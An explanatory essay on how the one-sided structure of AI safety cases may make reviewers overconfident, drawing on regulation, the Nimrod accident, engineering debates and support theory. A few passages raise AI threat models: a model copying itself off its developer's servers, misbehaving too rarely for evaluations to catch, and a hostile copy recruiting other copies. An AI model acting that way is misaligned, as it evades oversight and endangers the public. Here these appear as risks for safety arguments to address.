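# How the one-sided structure of AI safety cases may bias the reviewers who assess them

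## Safety cases and the people who review them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous driving write them, and AI developers have begun to do so for their most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transportation, where companies once demonstrated that a system was safe by showing that its design followed a set of rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A company that writes a safety case must instead argue that the system, used in a particular way, does not pose unacceptable risk.

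Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and some critics say the method produces a false sense of assurance. One possible cause is that a safety case's author argues that the system is safe, and usually nobody has the job of arguing that it isn't. Reviewers (anyone who judges a safety case without having written it, such as regulators, auditors, outside evaluators, or internal committees) may therefore become more confident than the evidence warrants.

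### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to spend a year selling access to a language model that is weaker than the leading ones. A very short safety case for that decision might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Offering the model to customers for twelve months carries less than a 0.1% probability of a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. |
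| Argument step | For a model of this kind only two routes to catastrophe are realistic: a customer uses it to attack a power grid, or the model copies itself out of the developer's servers and acts on its own. If neither can happen, the top-level claim holds. |
| Subclaim 1 | Customers cannot use the model to take down a power grid. |
| Subclaim 2 | The model cannot copy itself out of the developer's servers. |
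| Argument step for subclaim 1 | A red team (specialists who play the attacker) listed the ways someone might use the model in such an attack, and wrote test tasks that stand in for each. A model that fails the tasks cannot give the help an attacker would need. |
| Evidence | A test report: the model failed every task, even after engineers trained it further on examples of people solving them. |
| Assumptions | The red team thought of whatever real attackers would think of. The extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it. Nobody steals the model. New software built around the model will not make it much more capable within the year. |

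The argument for subclaim 1 is what Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call an inability argument: the system could not cause the harm even if nobody restrained it. They also describe control arguments, which rest on restraints such as monitoring; trustworthiness arguments, which rest on the system's reliably good behavior; and deference arguments, which rest on the judgment of AI advisors that have earned trust. They expect developers to move from inability arguments to the other three, in roughly this order, as models become more powerful and inability becomes harder to defend.

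Most of the difficulty is in the bottom row of the table. A flawless test report may still leave open whether the red team thought of everything. Clymer and colleagues consider that assumption hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to find every strategy, or the best supporting software for a given task. The developer has to argue that its team was at least competitive with real attackers. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise counts a red team's failure to break a safety method as evidence only if the team had good incentives to succeed. Buhl and colleagues handle the assumption about new software with a buffer. In their sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training, and must write a new case once progress has used up the buffer.

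Engineers in older industries make assumptions too, but they usually start from a specification. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, and often test it without a settled standard of correct behavior. A reviewer of an AI safety case must therefore take more on trust than a reviewer of a safety case for, say, a braking system.

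Authors usually draw such an argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation is a flow chart in which rectangles hold the claims ("goals") and parallelograms hold the strategies for supporting them. Some authors also attach a probability to each box and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the notation Lee and colleagues use, has three elements. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system, evidence is an artifact such as a test result, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

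### What the reviewer has to decide

The reviewer of the small case must judge whether the probability of a catastrophe during the twelve months is below the 0.1% threshold. That figure comes from Clymer and colleagues, who offer it as an example and want lower thresholds for worse outcomes. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a far stricter threshold of one in ten million per year for an event that kills a thousand people or more.

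A reviewer can err by accepting an unsafe system, which exposes the public to a catastrophe, or by rejecting a safe one, which deprives the developer of revenue and customers of any benefit from the model. Call the loss from a catastrophe *L*, the loss from withholding the model *B*, and the probability of catastrophe *p*. The expected loss from accepting is *p* × *L*, so the reviewer should accept when *p* is smaller than *B*/*L*. If the loss from a catastrophe would be a thousand times the loss from withholding the model, the threshold is 0.1%. Real reviewers also have intermediate options, such as asking for more tests or approving a narrower release, which let them act on doubts with less loss than outright rejection.

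With a threshold this low, modest overconfidence (more confidence than the reviewer's accuracy warrants) can reverse the decision. Suppose the argument in the table has a probability *q* of containing a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a 5% chance of catastrophe while a sound one would leave almost none. The overall risk is then about *q* × 5%, which stays under 0.1% only if *q* is under 2%. A reviewer who puts *q* at 1% approves the model. If the evidence warranted 10%, that reviewer has accepted a risk of 0.5%, five times the limit. These numbers are invented, but whenever the threshold is low, a reviewer is mostly estimating the chance that the argument is wrong.

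Experience will not correct such a reviewer quickly. A committee that approved one model a month, each with a true risk of 0.5%, would wait nearly seventeen years on average for the first catastrophe, and its record would look perfect until then. Under those conditions, reviewers would find it very hard to learn calibration, or even to check whether their stated probabilities match how often the claims they judge turn out true. A wrongful rejection, by contrast, is likely to bring an immediate complaint from a developer who knows the system well and wants to sell it.

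### Who writes and who reviews, as of late 2026

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in three stages: the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. This process is still largely voluntary for AI. The rules in the EU, California and New York call for documents closely related to the safety case: a safety framework and a report on the risks of a particular model.

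A framework is a company's general policy for managing severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists five as they stood in November 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. A safety case, by contrast, concerns one system. According to Buhl and colleagues, its author must show that the company followed its framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

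Some developers have voluntarily moved toward full safety cases. In 2024 AISI noted that Anthropic's plans for more capable models included "affirmative cases" and that Google DeepMind's framework called for a safety case tested by a red team. In its own research, AISI set out to sketch, with developers and outside groups, what arguments for future models might look like. It warned that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those available at the time. Google DeepMind has since published a case that a model is incapable of scheming (covertly working against its developer), and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

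**European Union.** The AI Act is binding. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, among other things. Providers usually show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a signatory promises. The provider writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses each model before putting it on the market, decides whether the risk meets those criteria, and reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider has obeyed the Act.

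So the provider makes the first judgment about its own model, and the Code adds reviewers. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign four responsibilities among its own people (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and take steps to ensure that those people approach risk in a "reasoned and balanced" way. Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarizes two exemptions, one for a model that is similarly safe to one that already complies and one for a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

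Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has also been able to enforce the Act against these providers. It may demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a unit that small will have trouble working out for itself every objection that a provider has left out.

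California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its heaviest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework. When they release a model, which the law does not require anyone to approve, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally.

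New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same publication duties starting January 1, 2027, under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). The Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) will then require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* includes a developer's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations.

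*紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) describes a new center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems independently and help New York State's new AI office, DIGIT, review the frameworks companies submit. It also reports that at a city council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically withholding a model that had not passed independent safety tests.

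Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the state's law, SB 315, as the first in the US to compel third-party audits of large AI developers. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the May 2026 version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the yearly audits begin in 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor sees unredacted documents. The auditor checks compliance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the purpose as confirming that companies meet "their own standards", so a developer that fully followed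 a weak framework could presumably pass.

None of the three state laws gives anyone the job of arguing against release.

### Author bias, omission and reader bias

The small safety case could leave its reviewer overconfident for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

A safety case may suffer from author bias, the tendency of those who write it to seek and include evidence that supports it. For example, a developer might run twelve tests and report only the ten that went well, or a red team might stop looking for new attacks once the results are good enough to publish. The bias can be deliberate or unintentional. Several of the rules above are relevant to it. California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though both exempt statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. An Illinois auditor with access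 to the full files might notice the two missing tests.

Even if the developer reported all twelve tests accurately, the document may contain no argument that the red team overlooked some line of attack, or that a third route to catastrophe exists. This omission makes the document one-sided, meaning that it presents arguments and evidence for a claim without a comparable case against it. The author has hidden nothing and has written what people ask for in a safety case.

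A reviewer who knows that a safety case presents only one side need not be misled, because they can look for the missing objections or trust the conclusion less. A very suspicious reviewer might overcorrect and reject a safe system. Reader bias is the failure to correct enough for the missing side. In the earlier arithmetic, the reviewer who puts the chance of a serious flaw at 1%, but would have put it at 10% after reading a competent opponent, has this bias even if every sentence in the safety case is true. Researchers can test for reader bias by giving reviewers the same evidence with and without the opposing argument.

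The burden of proof offers some protection. Buhl and colleagues state the usual presumption that a system counts as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. But this presumption only determines the outcome when the argument fails to convince. A reviewer who has not heard the counterarguments can apply it faithfully and still find a one-sided case more convincing than they should.

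A safety case can bias its reviewers even when its author is entirely honest, so neither penalties for false statements nor an audit that found every test result in order would remove the bias.

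## Why a safety case tends to present only one side

When an honest author presents only one side of the argument, it is usually because the standard definitions and method call for it. Safety cases are commonly defined as documents that support a conclusion, and the common method for writing one starts with that conclusion and works down to the evidence. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, concedes in *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) that critics who call such documents biased may well be right. The group writes about "assurance cases", a broader term that also covers arguments about properties such as security. It observes that a court hears both the prosecution and the defense, but an assurance case rarely contains anything except the case in favor.

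### What the definitions require

The working group set several official definitions side by side. The table paraphrases three of them and adds one for AI.

| Who defines it | What the author of a safety case must do |
|---|---|
| UK Military Aviation Authority | Argue, with evidence, that an air system is safe for a particular use and environment; the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" |
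| UK Civil Aviation Authority | Present enough arguments, evidence and assumptions to demonstrate that a facility or organization is adequately safe |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Describe the risk from a site: its hazards, the faults and accidents that could occur, and the reasonably practicable measures needed to prevent or minimize harm |
| Buhl and colleagues, for frontier AI | Argue from evidence, step by step, that the system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it |

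An author who follows either aviation definition has to conclude in favor of the system. A nuclear operator can satisfy the third definition by describing what could go wrong and what people must do about it, without declaring the site safe. The working group assumes that the license holder makes that judgment after reading the document, and it considers the distinction important.

It would be easy to make too much of this, though.

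The nuclear regulator also expects a trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence". An operator who lists the measures against a fire has not argued that they might fail. AI researchers have adopted the definition of a safety case that requires a favorable conclusion. Buhl and colleagues cite the Ministry of Defence for their definition, and Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm.

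If a safety case must by definition show that the system is safe, then a careful document showing that this claim can't yet be supported looks like a failed safety case, or not a safety case at all. The working group insists that such a document is a successful safety case, because people badly need to know when a system isn't ready. It suggests redefining a safety case so that the author argues "without bias" for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system. Changing the wording would cost little, the group says, but revisiting existing cases could cost a great deal, and authors would still have unconscious preferences.

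### From the conclusion down to the evidence

Tim Kelly of the University of York devised the six-step method that many authors use to build the argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, applies it to an insulin pump. The author first states the claim, "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and then defines its terms. "Adequately safe", for example, means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Next the author chooses a strategy, in this case addressing the identified hazards one by one, and says where the list of hazards comes from. The pump's hazard log lists blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. The author writes a new claim for each hazard and repeats the steps for each claim until every branch ends in something concrete, such as a test report.

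If the engineers never considered that the pump could give a patient an electric shock, the log would have three entries and the tree three branches, and a reviewer would find evidence at the bottom of each branch. The diagram would look the same if electric shock were impossible. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have to stop reading the argument and think about how a pump could harm a patient.

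The theory behind these diagrams allows for objections. Hawkins points out that safety-case notations build on the work of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who broke arguments into parts in the 1950s. One of those parts was the rebuttal, a circumstance in which the claim would fail. But rebuttals had only a small place in Goal Structuring Notation, the flow-chart format from the previous section. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) notes that authors could color a claim yellow to signal counter-evidence, but the notation gave them no way to work out what followed from that evidence.

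Once the tree is drawn, the author needs evidence for the claims at the ends of its branches. The working group describes how authors enter "aspirational" claims that have no support yet, then plan activities to produce it. It warns that these claims can become self-fulfilling prophecies unless someone reviews them critically and the activities include a search for counter-evidence.

There is still a good reason to work in this order. Chris Hobbs, a safety specialist at BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars, trains and medical devices, recommends agreeing on the argument before anyone collects evidence. Otherwise, he says in Hobbs and White's interview *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, authors fall into confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what they already believe. An author who settles the argument first can at least ask the reviewers whether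 it would convince them, and can't quietly reshape it to fit whatever test results are available.

Settling the argument first does not stop engineers from searching one-sidedly for evidence. Hobbs says that when engineers are asked for an argument that a system is safe, they look for evidence that it is safe. He illustrates this with a puzzle in which the audience sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and has to discover the rule behind them by proposing further numbers. People propose 12, 14 and 16, hear that all three fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers, or adding two. The actual rule is that each number must be larger than the one before, which nobody discovers until someone tries a number like 137. The earlier guesses fit all of these rules, so they could not show which was correct.

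Something similar happened at QNX, which requires programmers to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they put a change out for review. For years the people preparing the safety case asked whether programmers followed this process. The programmers said they did, and an audit of some random reviews supported this. Then the company asked the opposite question, whether anyone could think of an occasion when somebody had not followed it. Some programmers could. When a reviewer sent code back for changes, its author did not always publish new results with the next version. These programmers had worried about this for some time but had never had a good occasion to mention it.

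Hobbs reports that this way of asking turned up more than twenty problems that earlier safety cases had missed, although auditors had accepted every one of those cases. The comparison is rough, because a second look with the old questions might also have found some of them. Still, it shows how authors and auditors can both miss a problem that the company's own staff already know about, even when no one is trying to mislead anyone.

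*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation an author uses influences the structure of the argument. In his later paper, Hobbs describes the result only as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias. This finding is about the arguments authors produce, and it leaves open whether reviewers who read them become too confident.

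The evidence about reviewers is mostly testimony. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Kelly has warned that large, colorful diagrams make both the people who draw them and the people who view them overconfident. Both complaints came up again after the accident that most damaged the reputation of safety cases.

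### The Nimrod accident

On September 2, 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refueling in midair. It exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, published in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) traces the danger to design choices and modifications from the 1960s onward. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed nobody. Later the aircraft flew more missions as it aged, while the Ministry of Defence went through budget cuts and a reorganization. He thinks the safety case of 2004–05 was the best chance to catch the problem.

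The military had left the entire safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few knew it existed. The manufacturers handed it over and had it signed off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks still lacked proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230, and they had not addressed the missing fire suppression at all. The review, as Hawkins quotes it, called the result "virtually worthless as a safety tool". It also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft.

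Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, and two of them directly describe one-sidedness. Authors argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe, and they tended to give the customer the answer it wanted. A third shortcoming, that auditors looked at process rather than substance, explains why nobody corrected the omission. The other nine include excessive length, obscure language, neglect of the aircraft's age and the absence of the people who operate it. Any of these could undermine a safety case even if it devoted half its pages to objections.

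The reviewers could also have caught the unfinished work without an opponent, since someone who went through the risks one at a time would presumably have noticed that two in five lacked proper mitigation. The Nimrod case is therefore good evidence that a large, expensive document can reassure people who have not properly read it, but weaker evidence that careful readers of a one-sided document reach the wrong conclusion. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making things safe. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable", although he wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would take safety for granted.

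### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, turned these complaints into a general argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that authors who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. She thought the people certifying a system should instead be "attempting to show that it is unsafe". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group quotes this advice with some sympathy but thinks that people who looked only for danger would have the opposite bias.

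Leveson's argument was about author bias. In a 2014 debate on an engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae described her as also making a claim about reader bias, that a regulator who works through the developer's evidence slips into the developer's way of thinking and stops acting as an adversary. The two claims need separate evidence.

Leveson's paper also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had suffered much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop the British offshore regime after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, disagreed. In a review with the same title as her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he wrote that she gave no source and that British North Sea data did not support the claim. But the statistics he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did, so they can't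 show what changed when it was introduced. He acknowledged that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases. Leveson wrote in 2014 that linking countries' accident rates to their styles of regulation was "dicey at best". The two ended up fairly close on this point, and there is little evidence for either side.

Wilkinson cited a study of opinions, a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, in some cases because a company had never before examined its operations so systematically. Views on whether the rules had improved safety culture were mixed. These findings favor having companies write safety cases, but the documents could still mislead the people who review them. Wilkinson accepted Leveson's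 point about confirmation bias and said that Britain and Australia rely on regulators to challenge each document rigorously for that reason. His defense of safety cases therefore depends on having such regulators. Leveson doubted that the US government would pay for enough of them, or find people able to evaluate whatever argument a company chose to submit.

Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, disagreed with Leveson about whether detailed rules would lead to less bias than safety cases. He agreed with her about human nature but thought that no system of regulation escapes the bias, since the developer always supplies the evidence and can always be selective. He asked her for a real example of strict rules reducing it. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) gave no example but answered that a company following a required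 process does not choose what to tell the regulator and does not leave out negative evidence.

Her answer works reasonably well for authors. In the small AI safety case from the previous section, a rule that the developer must run twelve specified tests and report all twelve would have removed the temptation to report only ten. But whoever wrote the rule could have forgotten a thirteenth test, and a regulator with a completed checklist has no particular reason to think of it. As Wilkinson put it, prescriptive rules are in a sense a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

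Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, teaches logic and works with safety assessors. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), he argued that confirmation bias is a psychological phenomenon, so critics who allege it have to show it in individual assessors. An assessor of a safety case deals with a set of arguments with supporting evidence, and probably a couple of the people who wrote them. So does an assessor in civil aviation, where some people would say there are no safety cases. Ladkin knew companies that submitted identical arguments for identical equipment under both systems, and he reasoned that the same thing should happen in both assessors' minds.

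In decades of teaching, Ladkin had seen no systematic effect of confirmation bias on students' ability to judge arguments once they had learned the methods. He also saw no systematic bias in the six to twelve professional assessors he worked with closely. The distortion he did see came from vague standards. One rule let companies reuse software with "adequate documentation" of its record in service but did not define "adequate". Companies were outraged when they learned how much the assessors expected, and assessors came under pressure to accept less. He wanted clearer standards of evidence, with or without safety cases.

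Ladkin's comparison makes it hard to blame the safety-case format in particular, but it does not show that the assessors are unbiased. In both systems the applicant supplies the argument, so the same psychology could make both sets of assessors equally overconfident. His impression of his colleagues deserves some weight, but serious accidents are too rare to test it.

Ladkin had conceded more than his conclusion suggests. A day earlier, he had described a reader who faces hundreds of pages, half of them too technical to follow, and accepts the conclusion because dedicated and honest people obviously worked hard on it. He called this "a bias worthy of a name", but he wanted to keep the term confirmation bias for someone who believes a thing, acts on it, and ends up believing it more strongly for no other reason. Leveson replied that psychologists do not define it so narrowly. The label hardly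 matters for a reviewer of AI safety cases, and what Ladkin described is close to reader bias.

Ladkin had also asked why the engineers who check aircraft designs in the United States did not suffer from confirmation bias "in spades". Ferrell (2014), in the *NYTimes* thread, credited the way the work is organized. Several engineers and government specialists look at most of the data, in effect checking one another's work, and at least one of them is supposed to be free of cost and schedule pressure. They ask many what-if questions. The arrangement fails when political pressure intrudes or when reviewers check the form of the data and neglect its content, which Ferrell thought was happening more and more. He expected safety cases to raise the same problem to the same degree. If he is right, aviation's reviewers stay balanced because other people question them, and the format of the document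 matters less.

Two other replies are about the people who write safety cases. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, recalled writing a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An official inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device, and White at first expected to show that it made the train safer, but concluded from the evidence that removing or disabling it would lower the overall risk. An author can evidently start from a claim and end up rejecting it. White considered an author who ignored unfavorable evidence dishonest, and noted that people can also hide a bad test result under prescriptive rules. But White had evidence strong enough to overturn the claim. The QNX situation is harder because nobody asked for the unfavorable facts, so they never reached the author.

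Hawkins accepts most of the criticism and blames poor practice. He thinks authors should treat the top-level claim as something to assess, and should start early, because an author who writes after the engineers have finished is under pressure to show that the product is safe and has little chance to change it. He does not think authors need new notations or software. In his own method, the author pauses after each layer of the tree to look for reasons the new claims might be wrong.

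Kelly's six steps don't include that pause, and Hawkins evidently thought it was needed. An author could follow the original steps correctly and still produce a document with no objections in it. Hawkins is probably right that a conscientious engineer can write a balanced safety case in the existing notation, but a developer with a product to sell may not do more than the method requires.

### The same dispute over AI

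In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, meaning that having to argue that a model is safe would make them think less clearly. He expects that a company unable to write a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway, so its researchers would be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible, and employees would be less likely to look for signs of danger.

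Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports. A risk report would gather all the significant evidence about a company's current and near-future catastrophic risks, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. It would present the strongest arguments on both sides but wouldn't have to state how large the risk is. Outside experts with no financial stake would review it and comment publicly. He admits that a company could play down its problems here too, but thinks it helps if the writers' stated job is to find the strongest arguments for and against risk.

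Greenblatt takes seriously the objection that risk reports could weaken the burden of proof on developers. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can hide unfavorable evidence or decline to look for it. Under a safety-case rule, the public conclusion would then be that the company can't show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. With a risk report, the conclusion might be that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that a missing or shoddy safety case would alarm anyone enough to make them act. He also expects that requiring safety cases would, by default, produce bad ones. He would let developers include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticize it.

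Joshua Clymer, who led the writing of *Safety Cases*, has had nearly the opposite experience of writing safety cases. He expects them to be valuable mostly because they make researchers think more clearly. For example, while considering how a developer could argue that a model was safe, he saw that it might behave dangerously too rarely for any evaluation to catch, but still do so once people were using it. The copy that turned hostile might then persuade the other copies to join it. This problem led him to think that developers may need a varied set of models that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

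Clymer and Greenblatt could both be right, because they have different authors in mind. Clymer was free to point out any flaw he found in the argument. An employee whose company has already chosen a release date may feel obliged to hide the same flaw, or may prefer not to look for it. A reviewer benefits from the clearer thinking Clymer describes only if the author writes down the problems as well as the solutions. Clymer thinks risk reports are the better framing for policy in the near term.

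In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply to Greenblatt from the perspective of traditional safety engineering, saying that he has rediscovered an old complaint. Engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for bureaucratic exercises that merely confirm what a company wants to hear, and they regard such exercises as a misuse of the safety case. A proper safety case develops from a search for hazards that begins before the system is built and continues until it is retired. On this account, safety cases should always have collected evidence about risk, as Greenblatt wants.

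Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are in danger of missing this because they write their cases late. They say much of the AI literature treats a model as safe to release because its developer has tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers do crash-related tests too, but an airliner is fit to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because its test flights ended safely. Feakins and colleagues praise the rigor of AI testing and do not accuse researchers of setting out to write confirmatory documents.

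Starting a safety case early would help with author bias, since engineers who find a hazard during design can still remove it at reasonable cost and have less to defend. It would do less to reduce the reviewer's bias. The example tree from Feakins and colleagues starts with the goal "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact" and divides it into two dangers, a model that hides its real aims from its developers and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The branches below cite controls from development, deployment and the period after release. A reviewer would learn far more from this tree than from a single test report, but would still have to think of any third danger without its help.

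## How the description of a risk changes its judged probability

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied people in roughly the reviewer's position, who judge how likely an event is from an incomplete list of the ways it could happen. They tend to give too little weight to whatever the list leaves out. The best-known explanation is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler introduced in *Support Theory* (1994) and Tversky extended with Yuval Rottenstreich in 1997. The theory concerns probability judgments in general, so applying it to reviewers of safety cases is an inference, and in places a shaky one.

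### Support theory

Support theory assigns judged probabilities to descriptions of events, which it calls hypotheses, rather than to the events themselves, as ordinary probability theory does. Rottenstreich and Tversky found that people gave "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" a higher probability than "homicide", even though the two descriptions cover exactly the same deaths.

Each hypothesis has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. Support can come from data, such as a city's murder rate, or from an impression, such as how well a student fits the stereotype of an engineer. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for a person who knows that exactly one of two hypotheses, A and B, is true:

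P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The judged probability of A rather than B is P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. The judged probability of B rather than A has the same denominator, with s(B) as the numerator, so the two judgments sum to one. With support of 6 for A and 2 for B, for example, they are 6/8 and 2/8. Psychologists call this binary complementarity. If it holds, the probability reviewers give when asked how likely a model is to be dangerous will be one minus the probability they would give if asked how likely it is to be safe.

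Changing the description is another matter. To unpack a hypothesis is to describe it by listing the specific ways it could be true. If *H* is homicide, *Ha* homicide by an acquaintance and *Hs* homicide by a stranger, the theory assumes that

s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs)

People generally give "homicide" no more support than the two-part description, and they give that description no more support than the total they reach when they assess the two parts separately. The judged probability of A therefore tends to rise when A is unpacked and fall when B is unpacked.

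Koehler and his coauthors offer two reasons for this. A list may remind people of something they had overlooked, or it may draw their attention to something they already knew. Rottenstreich and Tversky's trial problem probably involves the first. They described a criminal trial and asked one group how likely it was that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another how likely "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" was. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that the second group's median estimate was higher, perhaps because some people in the first group had forgotten that juries can fail to agree.

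### Experiments with doctors

Doctors, who judge probabilities as part of their work, make the same mistake. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told both groups that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%.

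On the short list, "none of the above" included the three extra diagnoses, so its probability should have equaled the total for those three and "none of the above" on the long list. Doctors with the short list gave it 50%, while doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities 69%. Most of the difference went to gastroenteritis, which got 31% from doctors with the short list and 16% from doctors with the long one. Appendicitis is an obvious diagnosis to consider in a patient with this pain, so it seems unlikely that the doctors had just forgotten it.

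The second experiment makes forgetting an even less likely explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for leaving it but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should total 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. Physicians don't need to be reminded that a patient might live for five years or fifteen, so they evidently gave more weight to the outcome in the question than to the unnamed alternatives.

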